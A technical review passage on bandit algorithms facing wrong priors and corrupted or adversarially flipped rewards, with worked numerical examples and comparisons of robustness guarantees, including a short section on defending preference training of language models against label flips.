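Suppose a reader sees 20 articles, TV is 0.01, and B is 1. The wrong prior loses the learner at most 8 clicks out of a possible 20. For a reader who sees 100 articles, the formula gives 200, although nobody can lose more than 100 clicks in 100 rounds. The bound is useful only for short tasks and priors that are almost right, because once TV reaches 1/(2H), it is no lower than the largest possible loss. That threshold is 0.005 for 100 rounds and 0.00005 for the nearly 10,000 rounds of the vaccine survey.

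One factor of H arises because the wrong prior may change the learner's choice in any round, and the other because the proof then allows for losing everything the reader could have contributed. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a pair of priors for which the loss is close to H² × TV/2, a quarter of the upper bound when B is 1. Their construction needs far more arms than rounds and a TV well below 1/H. A better bound would therefore need further assumptions about the problem.

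Exploring more does not necessarily make the learner less sensitive to its prior. In one variant of Thompson sampling, the learner makes k draws from its beliefs instead of one and chooses the arm with the highest value in any of them. Both the upper bound and the loss in the worst-case construction become k times as large.

### A pretrained model as the prior

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, use a pretrained sequence model in place of an explicit prior. On a news site, the model predicts the next reader's response to an article from its headline and earlier readers' responses. Before each choice, the model fills in all the missing responses to every article one at a time, treating each generated response as data when predicting the next. The learner then recommends the article with the highest average in the completed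 table, discards the generated responses and records the real one. If the model's predictions are correct, this is equivalent to Thompson sampling.

The model has to generate whole sequences because a single prediction does not show how uncertain it is about an article. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side that is. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After that toss, every later result of the second coin is known, while the fair coin is as unpredictable as before. A learner that generates only the next outcome cannot tell the two coins apart, and it can go on losing a constant amount per round even if every prediction is accurate.

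For K arms and T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per round is at most

√(K ln K / (2T)) + √(K × L / 2).

L is the model's expected excess loss, compared with the true distribution, over a full sequence of T responses to one article. The loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With 10 articles and L = 0.01, the first term falls from 0.11 after 1,000 rounds to 0.01 after 100,000, while the second stays at 0.22.

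Cai and colleagues give a reason why the loss can persist, though an upper bound that does not shrink does not prove that it does. If a correct model gives an arm a probability below 1/T of being best, Thompson sampling tries that arm less than once on average over T rounds. This screening accounts for much of the value of a good model. Suppose a site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 rounds, and the headlines reduce the plausible candidates to 10. The bound on average regret per round then falls from 0.59 to 0.16. But if the model wrongly screens out a good article, the learner never collects the responses that would correct the model.

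The loss can stay constant however long the horizon T is. In an invented example, a safe arm always pays 0.5, while a risky arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. Half of all risky arms pay 1, but the pretrained model assigns each a probability of only 1/T² of doing so.

With T = 1,000, the model's probability is one in a million. Thompson sampling tries the risky arm with this probability in each round, so the chance that it ever does so in 1,000 rounds is about 0.1%. When the arm is good, the learner therefore loses 0.5 in almost every round. The average loss across good and bad risky arms is 0.25 per round. With T = 10,000, the model's probability is one in 100 million and the chance of ever trying the arm is about 0.01%, but the average loss is still 0.25. The bound is too loose to show how large this loss is, because the large prediction error pushes its second term above 1, the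 most that anyone can lose in a round.

By contrast, standard guarantees for Thompson sampling show that average regret falls to zero. As *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* points out, they typically assume a diffuse prior, such as one that treats all success rates as equally likely, which gives every arm a fair chance at the start. A pretrained model is useful because its prior is more informative than that.

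Cai and colleagues point out that analyses also differ in whether they keep the problem and the prior fixed as the horizon grows. In the example, if the model's probability stays at one in a million, the learner tries the risky arm after a million rounds on average. If the arm is good, one trial reveals it and the loss ends, so the average loss per round tends to zero as the horizon grows. Worst-case analyses instead allow a new, harder problem for every horizon, as the example does with its probability of 1/T². Both results are correct, but a correction that takes a million rounds doesn't help a charity that sends 1,000 emails.

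### When none of the candidate models is right

The candidate models may also all be wrong. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling in this case. Its main application is a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. In each period, the firm draws one of two demand models according to its current beliefs and charges the price that would maximise revenue if that model were true.

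Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models assume that sales fall by one unit for each unit added to the price. The high-demand model predicts sales of 12 minus the price and recommends a price of 6. The low-demand model predicts 8 minus the price and recommends 4. Real customers are more sensitive to price than this in market A and less sensitive in market B:

| | Average sales at price 6 | Average sales at price 4 |
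|---|---|---|
| High-demand model | 6 | 8 |
| Low-demand model | 2 | 4 |
| Market A (12.5 − 1.5 × price) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Market B (7.5 − 0.5 × price) | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In market A, the high-demand model recommends a price of 6, but sales at that price average 3.5, which is closer to the low-demand model's prediction. The low-demand model recommends a price of 4, where sales average 6.5, closer to the high-demand model's prediction. Because each model's price produces evidence for the other model, Dai and colleagues prove that the firm's beliefs never settle, however much data it collects. With these numbers, the evidence is equally strong in both directions, so in the long run the firm charges each price half the time. Revenue averages 26 at the lower price and 21 at the higher one, so the firm permanently loses an average of 2.5 per period compared with always charging 4. Its initial beliefs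 don't affect this long-run loss.

In market B, sales at each price support the model that led the firm to choose it, and the firm eventually settles on one price for good. Revenue averages 27 per period at a price of 6 and 22 at a price of 4. The firm's initial beliefs and chance variation in early sales determine which price it settles on. If it settles on 4, it loses 5 per period, and further sales strengthen its mistaken belief.

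Sometimes one of two models fits the data better whichever action the learner takes. Beliefs then converge to that model from any prior that gives both models some probability. Dai and colleagues list an average regret of zero for this case, but that assumes the better-fitting model also recommends the better action, which it may not. Suppose two email styles succeed at rates of 0.50 and 0.60. A model that predicts 0.60 and 0.50 fits both styles much better than one that predicts 0.10 and 0.95, but only the second recommends the better style. Thompson sampling would settle on the first model and keep choosing the worse style.

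If the true model is among the candidates, no arm can produce data that favour a wrong one on average. Dai and colleagues therefore expect beliefs to concentrate on the true model in most such cases, as long as the data can distinguish it from the others. They also argue that with more wrong candidates, beliefs are less likely to switch endlessly and more likely to settle on one model or a few, because endless switching would require the evidence to keep all the wrong candidates in balance.

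### Which errors more data can repair

A wrong prior mean is much easier to correct when the learner has little confidence in it. Suppose the learner uses Thompson sampling in a version of the earlier two-arm example where each reward is a success or a failure. Arm 1 has a known success rate of 0.5. The prior for arm 2's success rate is a Gaussian with mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.5/√n, as if the learner had already seen n trials of that arm. Arm 2's true success rate is 0.55.

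| Earlier trials assumed by the prior | Average wait for the first live trial of arm 2 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 rounds |
| 100 | 6 rounds |
| 1,000 | about 1,300 rounds |
| 2,000 | about 260,000 rounds |
| 4,000 | about 8 billion rounds |

The mean is equally wrong in every row, and the first live trial corrects very little of the error. With 1,000 assumed trials, the estimate needs about 1,000 real trials to reach 0.5. If each real trial moved the estimate by the average amount, this would take on the order of 100,000 rounds, because the learner rarely goes back to arm 2 at first.

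Real results from arm 2 would eventually correct the mean in every row, but more rounds on arm 1 would not, since they contain no information about arm 2. More synthetic labels with the same error would increase n and prolong the wait. High confidence does little harm by itself when the prior ranks the arms correctly and their rewards stay the same.

If the prior gives a model zero probability, no amount of data can raise it. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the data under that model, and zero times anything is zero. Data can in principle raise a prior probability of one in a million, but over 1,000 rounds such a prior has almost the same effect as a prior of zero.

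In a linear bandit, a Gaussian prior leaves every set of weights possible, so wrong answers from a language model can mislead the learner but cannot rule out the right weights. But if the features are poorly chosen, there may be no right weights to find. Suppose the risk of side effects matters much more to older respondents than to younger ones, and the features describe age and risk only separately. No set of weights can then represent that difference. More data would bring the learner closer to the best weights for the cases it observes, but it could still recommend the wrong vaccine to one of the age groups. The operator would have to add a feature that combines age and risk.

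## Corrupted feedback during live learning

A bandit learner treats every live reward as genuine, although some may be false. A faulty page may record the wrong outcome at random, or a competitor may deliberately send automated clicks. Random errors mostly slow the learner down, but an adversary can stop it from finding the best arm, even with far fewer false rewards, by placing them where they do the most harm.

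### Random flips

Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, study bandits whose rewards change at random before the learner sees them. They were interested in users who cause these errors themselves to protect their privacy. In randomised response, a survey method from 1965, each respondent uses a private coin toss to decide whether to answer truthfully, so no one else can tell whether a given answer is true. Website users could hide their clicks in the same way.

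Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 and flips with the same probability q for every arm. As with flipped synthetic labels, the arms keep their order while q is below 50%, but flipping multiplies every gap between their mean rewards by 1 − 2q. To tell two arms apart, a learner needs a number of trials roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, so flipping multiplies that number by about 1/(1 − 2q)².

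| Flip rate q | Apparent gap (true gap 0.2) | Trials needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.12 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.08 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.02 | 100 times |

The same factor appears in the regret bound that Gajane and colleagues prove for learners that know q. Leaving out smaller terms, regret over T rounds is at most

Σ 2 ln T / (Δ_a(1 − 2q)²),

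where Δ_a is the true gap between arm a and the best arm, and the sum runs over the inferior arms. With two arms, a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 92 without flips and 576 at q = 0.3.

For rare events, the factor of 6.25 is much too low. If two advertisements have click rates of 1% and 2%, and 30% of all outcomes flip, both appear to have click rates slightly above 30%, and nearly all the recorded clicks are false. Gajane and colleagues' lower bound implies that a good learner then needs about 83 times as many trials as it would with clean data.

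Flip rates that differ between arms can change which arm appears better. If an arm with a success rate of 0.7 has 30% of its rewards flipped and an arm with a rate of 0.6 has none, the better arm appears to succeed 58% of the time and the worse one 60%. More data then makes the learner more likely to choose the worse arm. Gajane and colleagues assume that each arm's flip rates are known, so the learner can convert the apparent success rate back into the true one. This assumption is reasonable when users follow an agreed privacy rule, but an operator with a faulty page would first have to measure how often it fails for each arm.

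The corruption budget C, which limits the total alteration to the rewards, is a poor way to describe random flips. At q = 0.3, about 3,000 of the rewards seen in 10,000 rounds are wrong by 1, so C is at least 3,000. A guarantee that adds C to the regret is then useless, since with a gap of 0.2 even a learner that always chose the worse arm would lose only 2,000. A longer horizon does not help because C grows in proportion to T. Such a guarantee has to cover an adversary who chooses which 3,000 rewards to falsify, which is much more harmful than flipping rewards at random.

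### An adversary with a limited budget

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary acts after the learner has set its probability of choosing each arm, but before the learner draws one. The adversary sees the true rewards, these probabilities and the history of earlier rounds. It is not told which arm the learner will draw, but this protects only learners that choose at random. Earlier rounds determine UCB's next choice, so the adversary can predict it.

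Many standard algorithms make their most important decisions on very little data. An elimination algorithm tries all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average reward is too far below another's to be explained by chance. With clean rewards, the number of trials this takes grows only with the logarithm of T. If false rewards make the best arm look bad during this short phase, the learner drops it, never tries it again, and loses reward in every later round. Lykouris and colleagues point out that a total corruption of order log T can be enough to cause this. UCB never permanently drops an arm, but it can neglect the best one for a very long time, as it did after misleading warm-start data.

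If the operator knows C, a simple remedy is to drop arms more cautiously. A total corruption of C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add C/n to the usual margin for chance. With high probability, the learner then keeps the best arm. However, the wider margin delays dropping worse arms even if nobody tampers with the rewards. With C = 100 and two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.2, the extra margins alone require 1,000 trials of each arm before the learner can drop the worse one, and the trials of that arm add 200 to the regret.

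### Learners at several speeds

Lykouris and colleagues reduce this loss by running two elimination algorithms side by side. In each round, the learner uses the slow one with probability 1/C and the fast one otherwise. The adversary cannot tell in advance which algorithm will receive a false reward, so the total corruption reaching the slow one is only about 1 on average, and it needs only a small extra margin. When the slow algorithm drops an arm, the fast one has to drop it too, which corrects any errors that false rewards have caused in the fast one.

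An operator who does not know C can use about log₂ T such algorithms, called layers. The learner picks layer 1 about half the time, layer 2 a quarter of the time, layer 3 an eighth, and so on. Whatever C turns out to be, some layer is slow enough to see little corruption, and its eliminations apply to all faster layers. With high probability, the regret is at most a constant times

Σ [(KC ln(KT/δ) + ln T) / Δ_a] × ln(KT/δ),

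where K is the number of arms and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

C multiplies the regret in this bound because the reliable layer learns slowly. With C = 100, the learner needs layer 7, which it uses once in 128 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this layer receives about 78 rewards, too few to separate two arms 0.2 apart. Until layer 7 has enough data, the faster layers may keep choosing the wrong arm.

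Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last, and never drops an arm. At the start of an epoch, it estimates each arm's gap, which is how far the arm is behind the best one, using only rewards from the previous epoch. It then tries each arm about 1/gap² times, so even an arm that looks bad gets some trials, and its estimate can recover.

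False rewards have a limited effect in this design. If the corruption in an epoch of N rounds is C', it shifts the estimates by about C'/N. These estimates guide the next epoch, whose length is at most about 4KN, so the additional regret there is of order KC'. The influence on later epochs fades quickly. In total, the regret is with high probability at most a constant times

KC + Σ (ln T / Δ_a) × ln((K/δ) ln T).

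With four arms, three of them each 0.2 worse than the best, and C = 100, the bound of Lykouris and colleagues is 6,000 and that of Gupta and colleagues is 415, ignoring constants and logarithms.

These figures compare how the bounds grow and are not estimates of what a learner would lose in practice. BARBAR's published settings are so cautious that with four arms, 10,000 rounds and a 95% guarantee, its first epoch would last about 37,000 rounds. It chooses arms uniformly at random during that epoch, so it would do so throughout a campaign the size of the vaccine survey. An operator could shorten the epochs, but the proof would no longer apply.

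No algorithm can avoid all dependence on C. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 in true rewards on average. Gupta and colleagues show that BARBAR can lose as much as KC, but leave open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor K in their bound without knowing C.

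### Linear and contextual bandits

The algorithms so far estimate each arm separately. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, treat a fixed list of k arms, each described by d features. Their algorithm also works in epochs. In each one, it picks a small set of arms that together provide information about all the features, tries each of them many times and averages the results. An adversary then has to falsify many rewards to shift any of these averages. If the learner knows C, regret is at most about

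√(dT ln(k/δ)) + d^1.5 × C ln T.

This guarantee holds even if the adversary sees which arm the learner has chosen before altering the reward. Here and in the rest of this section, C counts only alterations to the rewards of chosen arms.

Elimination needs to try the same arms repeatedly, which is impossible when the available arms change from round to round, as in the vaccine survey. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) gives this as the reason elimination does not carry over to contextual bandits. It also cites a finding that an adversary can make a linear contextual bandit choose any given arm in nearly all rounds, using a total amount of corruption that grows only logarithmically with T.

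LinUCB is vulnerable because each false reward enters its estimate at full strength. If c_s is the amount by which someone has altered the reward in round s, the estimation error gains a third term, Σ c_s x_s, besides those from the prior and from chance. This term adds at most

Σ |c_s| √(x_sᵀA_t⁻¹x_s)

to the error bound. For a cold start with feature vectors no longer than 1, the square root is at most 1, so the total is at most C. To keep the guarantee, the operator would have to add C to the constant in the exploration bonus. Since the bonuses add up to roughly √T over the whole run, the regret bound would then contain a term proportional to C√T.

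He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, remove the factor √T by giving less weight to rewards from unfamiliar situations. The weight in round s is

w_s = min(1, γ / √(x_sᵀA_s⁻¹x_s)),

where γ is a small constant. The learner then adds w_s x_s x_sᵀ to A and w_s r_s x_s to b. The denominator is the same square root as in the exploration bonus, so a reward counts less when the learner has little experience of similar feature vectors. A single false reward could do most harm in exactly those cases.

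For instance, if an arm has one feature that always equals 1 and γ = 0.1, the first reward in a cold start has a weight of only 0.1. The weights rise as data accumulate, and rewards count in full after about 180 trials. Early false rewards therefore matter less and less compared with later evidence. The algorithm does not detect which rewards are false, so it reduces the weight of early genuine rewards just as much.

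With these weights, corruption can add at most γC to the estimation error. He and colleagues set γ to roughly √d/C, which makes this no larger than the allowance for chance. The price is slower learning from unfamiliar feature vectors, and regret is at most about

d√T + dC,

apart from constants and logarithms. Earlier lower bounds show that some problems force a regret of order d√T and others one of order dC, so no algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee. The guarantee is still weak for a short campaign with many features. With 100 features and 10,000 rounds, d√T alone equals 10,000, the most that a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 could lose. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the weights to rewards that are not linear in the features, again with a bound that adds a corruption term.

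Bogunovic and colleagues show that a much simpler learner, a greedy one that always chooses the action it currently estimates to be best, can withstand corruption without knowing C if the contexts are diverse enough. The variation between contexts provides data about every feature, whichever actions the learner chooses, so an adversary cannot easily keep it from getting the data it needs to correct a mistake. The random attributes in the vaccine survey provide this kind of variation, although the theorem requires enough of it in every direction.

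### When the budget is unknown

The algorithm from He and colleagues requires the corruption budget, C, to set γ. If the operator does not know C, He and colleagues suggest using a guess, C̄. If the true budget is no larger than C̄, regret is at most about d√T + dC̄. If it is larger, there is no useful guarantee. Setting C̄ to √T keeps the bound at the same order as for clean rewards. Over 10,000 rounds, this covers a budget of 100, enough for 1% of the rewards to be completely false.

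No algorithm can do much better against an adversary who sees the learner's choices. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if a learner guarantees regret of at most R with clean rewards, then in some two-armed problem a corruption budget of 2R makes its regret grow in proportion to T. A learner with R = 200 over 10,000 rounds could therefore fail when the equivalent of 4% of its rewards is false. To keep R low, the learner must seldom try arms that look inferior. If the best arm is one of them, the learner sees so few of that arm's rewards that an adversary with a small budget can keep it looking inferior. They extend the result to problems with d features, where a budget of order R/d can be enough.

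An operator can therefore get more protection only by accepting more regret when the rewards are clean. Not knowing C adds a C² term to the regret bound of Bogunovic and colleagues' own algorithm. At C = √T, this term equals T, so the bound is vacuous.

This trade-off does not apply when the adversary must act before the learner draws its arm. BARBAR, for instance, needs no estimate of C. He and colleagues note that a general method by Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) would also make their algorithm work with an unknown budget against this weaker adversary. In click fraud, however, the fraudster is often the stronger kind of adversary, because a program that clicks on an advertisement has already seen which one the site chose.

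### Flipped comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to rate either one. In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two options in each round and observes only which one the person prefers. The vaccine bandit also learned from choices between two options, but each pair was already fixed in the survey. A dueling bandit's regret includes the shortfall of both chosen options, so the learner must eventually choose two good ones to keep its regret low.

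Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, were motivated by language models that learn from people's comparisons of their answers. They assume that each option has a hidden value r, linear in d features, and that a person prefers a to b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The link function σ turns a difference in value into a probability. An adversary sees the pair and the person's true answer, and may flip up to C answers. Each flip changes an answer completely, so the budget here is the number of flips.

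Their algorithm weights each comparison by the same rule as He and colleagues, applied to the difference between the two options' features. With a known C, regret is at most about

(d√T + dC) / κ,

where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. They also prove that for some link functions no algorithm can do much better. If C is unknown, they use a guess in the same way as He and colleagues, and the guarantee likewise fails when there are more flips than the operator allowed for.

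Dividing by κ can make the bound very large. When one option is far better than the other, nearly everyone prefers it, so the slope of σ is close to zero and further comparisons reveal little about how much better it is. With the common logistic link function and feature vectors of length at most 1, κ is about 0.1 if the weight vector can have length up to 1, and about 0.0025 if it can have length up to 3. A single flipped answer adds roughly 10d to the bound in the first case and 400d in the second.

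Di and colleagues also give a version for the logistic link that estimates the slope for each comparison instead of assuming the smallest one everywhere. This removes κ from the term that grows with √T, but not from the term for flipped answers, and it adds a large fixed term. With 10 features and a weight vector of length up to 3, the fixed term is about 150 million, and the new bound is lower than the old one only after more than a billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms in both figures. They report that the first algorithm outperformed existing dueling bandits under several types of false feedback, but on synthetic data.

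Random flips are again much less harmful than these bounds suggest. If each answer flips independently with a known probability q, the link function simply becomes

q + (1 − 2q)σ,

which still meets the conditions of Di and colleagues' first theorem. Its smallest slope is (1 − 2q)κ, so the theorem applies with C = 0 and the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q), or 2.5 at q = 0.3. This is the square root of 6.25, because worst-case regret grows with the square root of the amount of data the learner needs. Treating the same flips as the work of an adversary would add 0.3dT/κ, more than any learner could lose.

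At the other extreme, the adversary may control every comparison. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) lets the preferences change arbitrarily from round to round. It measures regret relative to the item with the best average record against the others over the whole run. For K items and T rounds, the best possible regret is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is about 1,000 for 10 items and 10,000 rounds. The average regret per round still tends to zero, but this regret is calculated from the preferences the adversary created, so it is unsuitable when someone falsifies people's answers.

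Flipped preferences also matter when a model learns from a fixed dataset. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, each pair labelled with the answer people preferred. For a simplified type of model, they can calculate before training how strongly flipping each label would affect the training step. The effect depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, so they do not need to know which labels are false. One version of their defence removes the pairs with the largest potential effect, up to an assumed maximum number of flips. Another keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

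Like uncertainty weights in a bandit, the defence limits the influence of the observations with which an adversary could do the most damage, but it also loses genuine information. Yang and colleagues calculate a general limit on how far the defended training step can move from the one that clean data would give. For 10,000 pairs and at most 100 flips, where the 100 largest potential effects average 0.8 and the next largest is 0.5, this limit is about 0.018, compared with 0.008 for undefended training. The general limit is always at least as high as the undefended one, so it cannot show that removing pairs helps. A tighter version, which uses the actual loss from removing them, could show this for a particular dataset. In tests on three preference datasets, removal helped most when the flips were concentrated among the pairs with large effects.

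In a bandit, a false reward can change which arms the learner tries next, and so which data it receives. A flipped label in a fixed dataset can also mislead the model, but it doesn't affect which other labels are collected.

### A wrong prior and false rewards together

Bayley and colleagues corrupted synthetic labels but not the real respondents' answers, while the learners of He and colleagues and of Di and colleagues start without earlier data. A deployed learner that is warm-started on earlier data could face both a misleading prior and corrupted feedback, and each problem can make the other worse.

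In the email campaign with 2,500 synthetic labels for each style, the second style's true success rate is 0.50. If the prior is correct, 100 fake successes raise the estimate of that rate from 0.50 to 0.52. In a cold start, 100 fake successes at the beginning would raise it to 0.99.

Now suppose the prior overrates this style at 0.75, above the best style's true rate of 0.70. The learner prefers the second style until its estimate falls below 0.70. If someone replaces a share of its live rewards with fake successes, the correction takes longer:

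| Share of rewards replaced by successes | Apparent success rate | Live trials before the estimate falls below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | about 625 |
| 20% | 0.60 | about 1,250 |
| 30% | 0.65 | about 2,500 |
| 40% | 0.70 | never |

The calculation assumes that the learner's estimate of the best style's success rate is already accurate, and it ignores chance and the exploration bonus. With a correct prior of 0.50, none of these shares would raise the second style's estimate above 0.70, so the learner would still rank the best style first. The fake successes do lasting damage here only because the prior already ranked the wrong style first.

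Uncertainty weights can further slow the correction of a weak prior. For the earlier arm, whose prior rests on ten trials with eight successes, six refusals bring the estimate below one half without weights. With γ = 0.1, it takes 14 refusals, because each one at first counts for only a third of a normal reward. The prior based on a hundred trials needs sixty refusals with or without weights, because the learner's uncertainty about that arm is already low enough that every live reward gets full weight.

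A pretrained sequence model, such as the one Cai and colleagues use in place of an explicit prior, can be either more or less sensitive to false rewards than LinUCB, depending on the sequences in its training data. In their example of a coin that always lands on the same side, a model that has learned this pattern perfectly predicts every later toss from the first one, so a false report of the first toss makes all those predictions wrong. After the same report, a learner with a uniform beta prior would only raise its estimated probability of the reported side from one half to two thirds.

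The model would be less fragile if a tenth of the results in its training sequences had been reversed at random. After one report of heads, it would be 90% sure that the coin always lands heads, and a report of tails would bring it back to 50%. Even if every report were true, it would need two matching reports to become about 99% sure.

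## Learners that limit the damage

An operator who distrusts a prior can start without it, but then loses its benefit if it was good. Several researchers have designed learners that try to keep much of this benefit while limiting the loss from a bad prior. The designs differ mainly in what they check the prior against. A proof that any learner must give something up to get this protection helps explain the drawbacks of each design.

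### The price of protection

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that a learner cannot take full advantage of accurate earlier data and also be as safe as a cold start when the data are wrong, unless it knows something about the data's bias. They compare two situations in which the earlier data are identical and favour arm 1, but real users prefer arm 1 in the first and arm 2 in the second. To benefit from the data in the first situation, the learner must rarely try arm 2, but in the second it can only discover that the data are wrong by trying arm 2.

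Suppose a campaign lasts a million rounds, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and arm 2 is 0.05 worse than arm 1 in the first situation and 0.05 better in the second. A good cold start loses about 550 in either situation. A learner that loses less than 5 in the first situation tries arm 2 fewer than 100 times. The average of so few rewards has a standard error of at least 0.1, as large as the difference between the two situations, so the learner cannot reliably tell them apart. Cheung and Lyu's bound implies that it loses at least about 1,700 on average in the second situation, three times as much as the cold start. Even unlimited earlier data would not help, because the data look the same in both situations.

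In this example, the theorem applies only to learners that cut regret by about 99% in the first situation, so it does not rule out smaller reductions.

Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, studies a related trade-off, in which the operator wants especially low regret when a favoured arm is the best one. If a learner guarantees regret of at most B relative to one arm, its worst-case regret relative to some other arm is at least of order KT/B, where K is the number of arms and T the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, a learner choosing among four email styles over 10,000 rounds can keep its worst-case regret at about 200 for every style if it favours none of them. Reducing this to 50 for one style raises it to about 800 for another, and reducing it to 20 raises it to about 2,000. Lattimore also gives algorithms that match this bound up to constant factors, so an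 operator can choose how much regret to risk on other arms in order to lower it on the favoured one.

*Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a similar pattern when the learner also sees an intermediate outcome, such as whether a donor opened the email, clicked a link, replied or did nothing. In a benign problem, the email affects donations only through that outcome, so the learner can pool what it learns from different emails. Ignoring logarithms, it can achieve any pair of regrets, one for benign problems and one for all others, if their product is at least KT and neither is below its own minimum. With 100 emails, four outcomes and 10,000 rounds, the product must be at least a million, so a learner can have a regret of 1,000 in both cases, or 200 in benign problems and 5,000 in the rest.

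### A stated limit on the bias

Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, gets around the impossibility result by asking the operator for more information. For each arm, the operator states a limit V on the difference between the average reward in the earlier data and the average among real users. If an arm has n earlier examples and N live trials, the learner computes two scores for it in round t:

plain score = live average + √(2 ln(2t/δ) / N)

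warm-start score = average of all N + n rewards + √(2 ln(2t/δ) / (N + n)) + V × n / (N + n)

Here δ is a small error probability that shrinks as t grows. The last term allows for the largest bias the operator thinks possible. If V is correct, both scores are very likely to be at least as high as the arm's true average reward, so the learner can safely use the lower one. It then chooses the arm whose lower score is highest. When V is large, the warm-start score exceeds the plain one and the earlier data have no effect.

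In the email campaign, the second style is 0.2 worse than the best and has 2,500 synthetic labels. Suppose these labels are unbiased, but the operator knows only that their bias is at most V. They then replace up to 2,500 × (1 − V/0.2)² live trials of that style in the regret guarantee:

| Stated limit V | Live trials that the 2,500 labels replace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 1,406 |
| 0.10 | 625 |
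| 0.15 | 156 |
| 0.20 or more | 0 |

The effect of biased labels depends on the direction of the bias. With V = 0.10, labels that overrate the second style by 0.10 replace no live trials, while labels that underrate it by 0.10 replace all 2,500. Underrating an inferior arm does no harm because it only makes the learner drop that arm sooner.

V protects against the dangerous error of underrating the best arm. In the earlier two-arm example, misleading data understated the better arm by 0.10. Setting V = 0.10 keeps that arm's score at or above its true reward of 0.55, while live trials bring the other arm's score down towards 0.50. With V = 0.03, the stated limit is smaller than the actual error, and the long delay can return.

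A limit that is both safe and useful is hard to find. Suppose a pilot survey collects 125 real answers about each style. The 95% margin of error for a success rate is then about 0.09, so V must be at least that large even if the labels match the pilot perfectly. At V = 0.09, the 2,500 labels for the second style replace about 760 live trials, but about one such limit in twenty would be false. If the operator accepts only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, V rises to 0.174 and the labels replace just 42 trials, fewer than the pilot's 125 answers.

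Longer campaigns need even more precise limits, because the labels substantially improve the worst-case guarantee only when V is well below √(K/T), which is 0.02 for four arms and 10,000 rounds. Cheung and Lyu tested MIN-UCB on simulated rewards with four arms. It did better than plain UCB when V was small and about the same when V was large. A version that always used the warm-start score did worse when V was loose.

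### Choosing the weight with live rewards

Zhang and colleagues do not ask the operator for a limit. Their algorithm, ARRoW-CB (Adaptive Reweighting for Robustly Warm-starting Contextual Bandits), uses live rewards to decide how much weight the warm-start data deserve. It works with costs, which are low when rewards are high, and repeats four steps:

1. With a small probability ε, choose an arm uniformly at random. Otherwise, follow the current policy.
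2. Observe the cost and divide it by the probability with which the learner chose that arm. Record zero for the other arms. On average over many rounds, these estimates are correct for every arm.
3. For each weight λ in a fixed list, fit the policy that minimises λ × (estimated live cost) + (1 − λ) × (warm-start cost).
4. Find the λ whose policies have had the lowest estimated live cost so far, and use its policy next. To avoid testing a policy on the data that produced it, judge each round by the policy fitted before that round.

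The weight ranges from 0, which uses only the warm start, to 1, which uses only the live data. The main version tries eight weights, including one that counts a warm-start example K/ε times as much as a live round, or 320 times with four arms and ε = 0.0125. The ratio is so large because a warm-start example shows the cost of every arm, whereas the live estimates for rarely chosen arms are very noisy.

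Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm does nearly as well as it would with the best weight on the list. So if the list includes 1, the algorithm's regret is close to that of the same learner without a warm start, however biased the warm-start data are. The additional regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

This does not contradict Cheung and Lyu's theorem, because the cold start in this comparison also chooses arms at random in a fixed share ε of rounds. Balancing the regret from random choices against what the learner gains from them gives an ε of about T^(−1/3) and regret of about T^(2/3). (The paper prints the exponent of ε as −2/3, which appears to be a slip.) Cheung and Lyu point out that ARRoW-CB's regret bound in their setting is at least of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With four arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 740, compared with 200 for √(KT), which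 UCB achieves up to logarithmic factors.

Random choices also let the learner detect a bad prior. In the email campaign, suppose the prior makes it send the second style although the first is better. With ε = 0.0125, it sends the first style only about once in 320 rounds. The standard error of its loss estimate for that style then takes roughly 9,600 rounds to fall to half the true difference of 0.2 between the two styles. Increasing ε to 0.1 reduces this to about 1,200 rounds, but the random choices then add about 225 to regret over 10,000 rounds, compared with 28 at the lower rate.

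ARRoW-CB's formal guarantee is of little use at this scale. With four arms, eight weights and ε = 0.0125, the guarantee's term for choosing the weight exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first 7.5 million rounds of the campaign. The evidence for ARRoW-CB is therefore mainly experimental.

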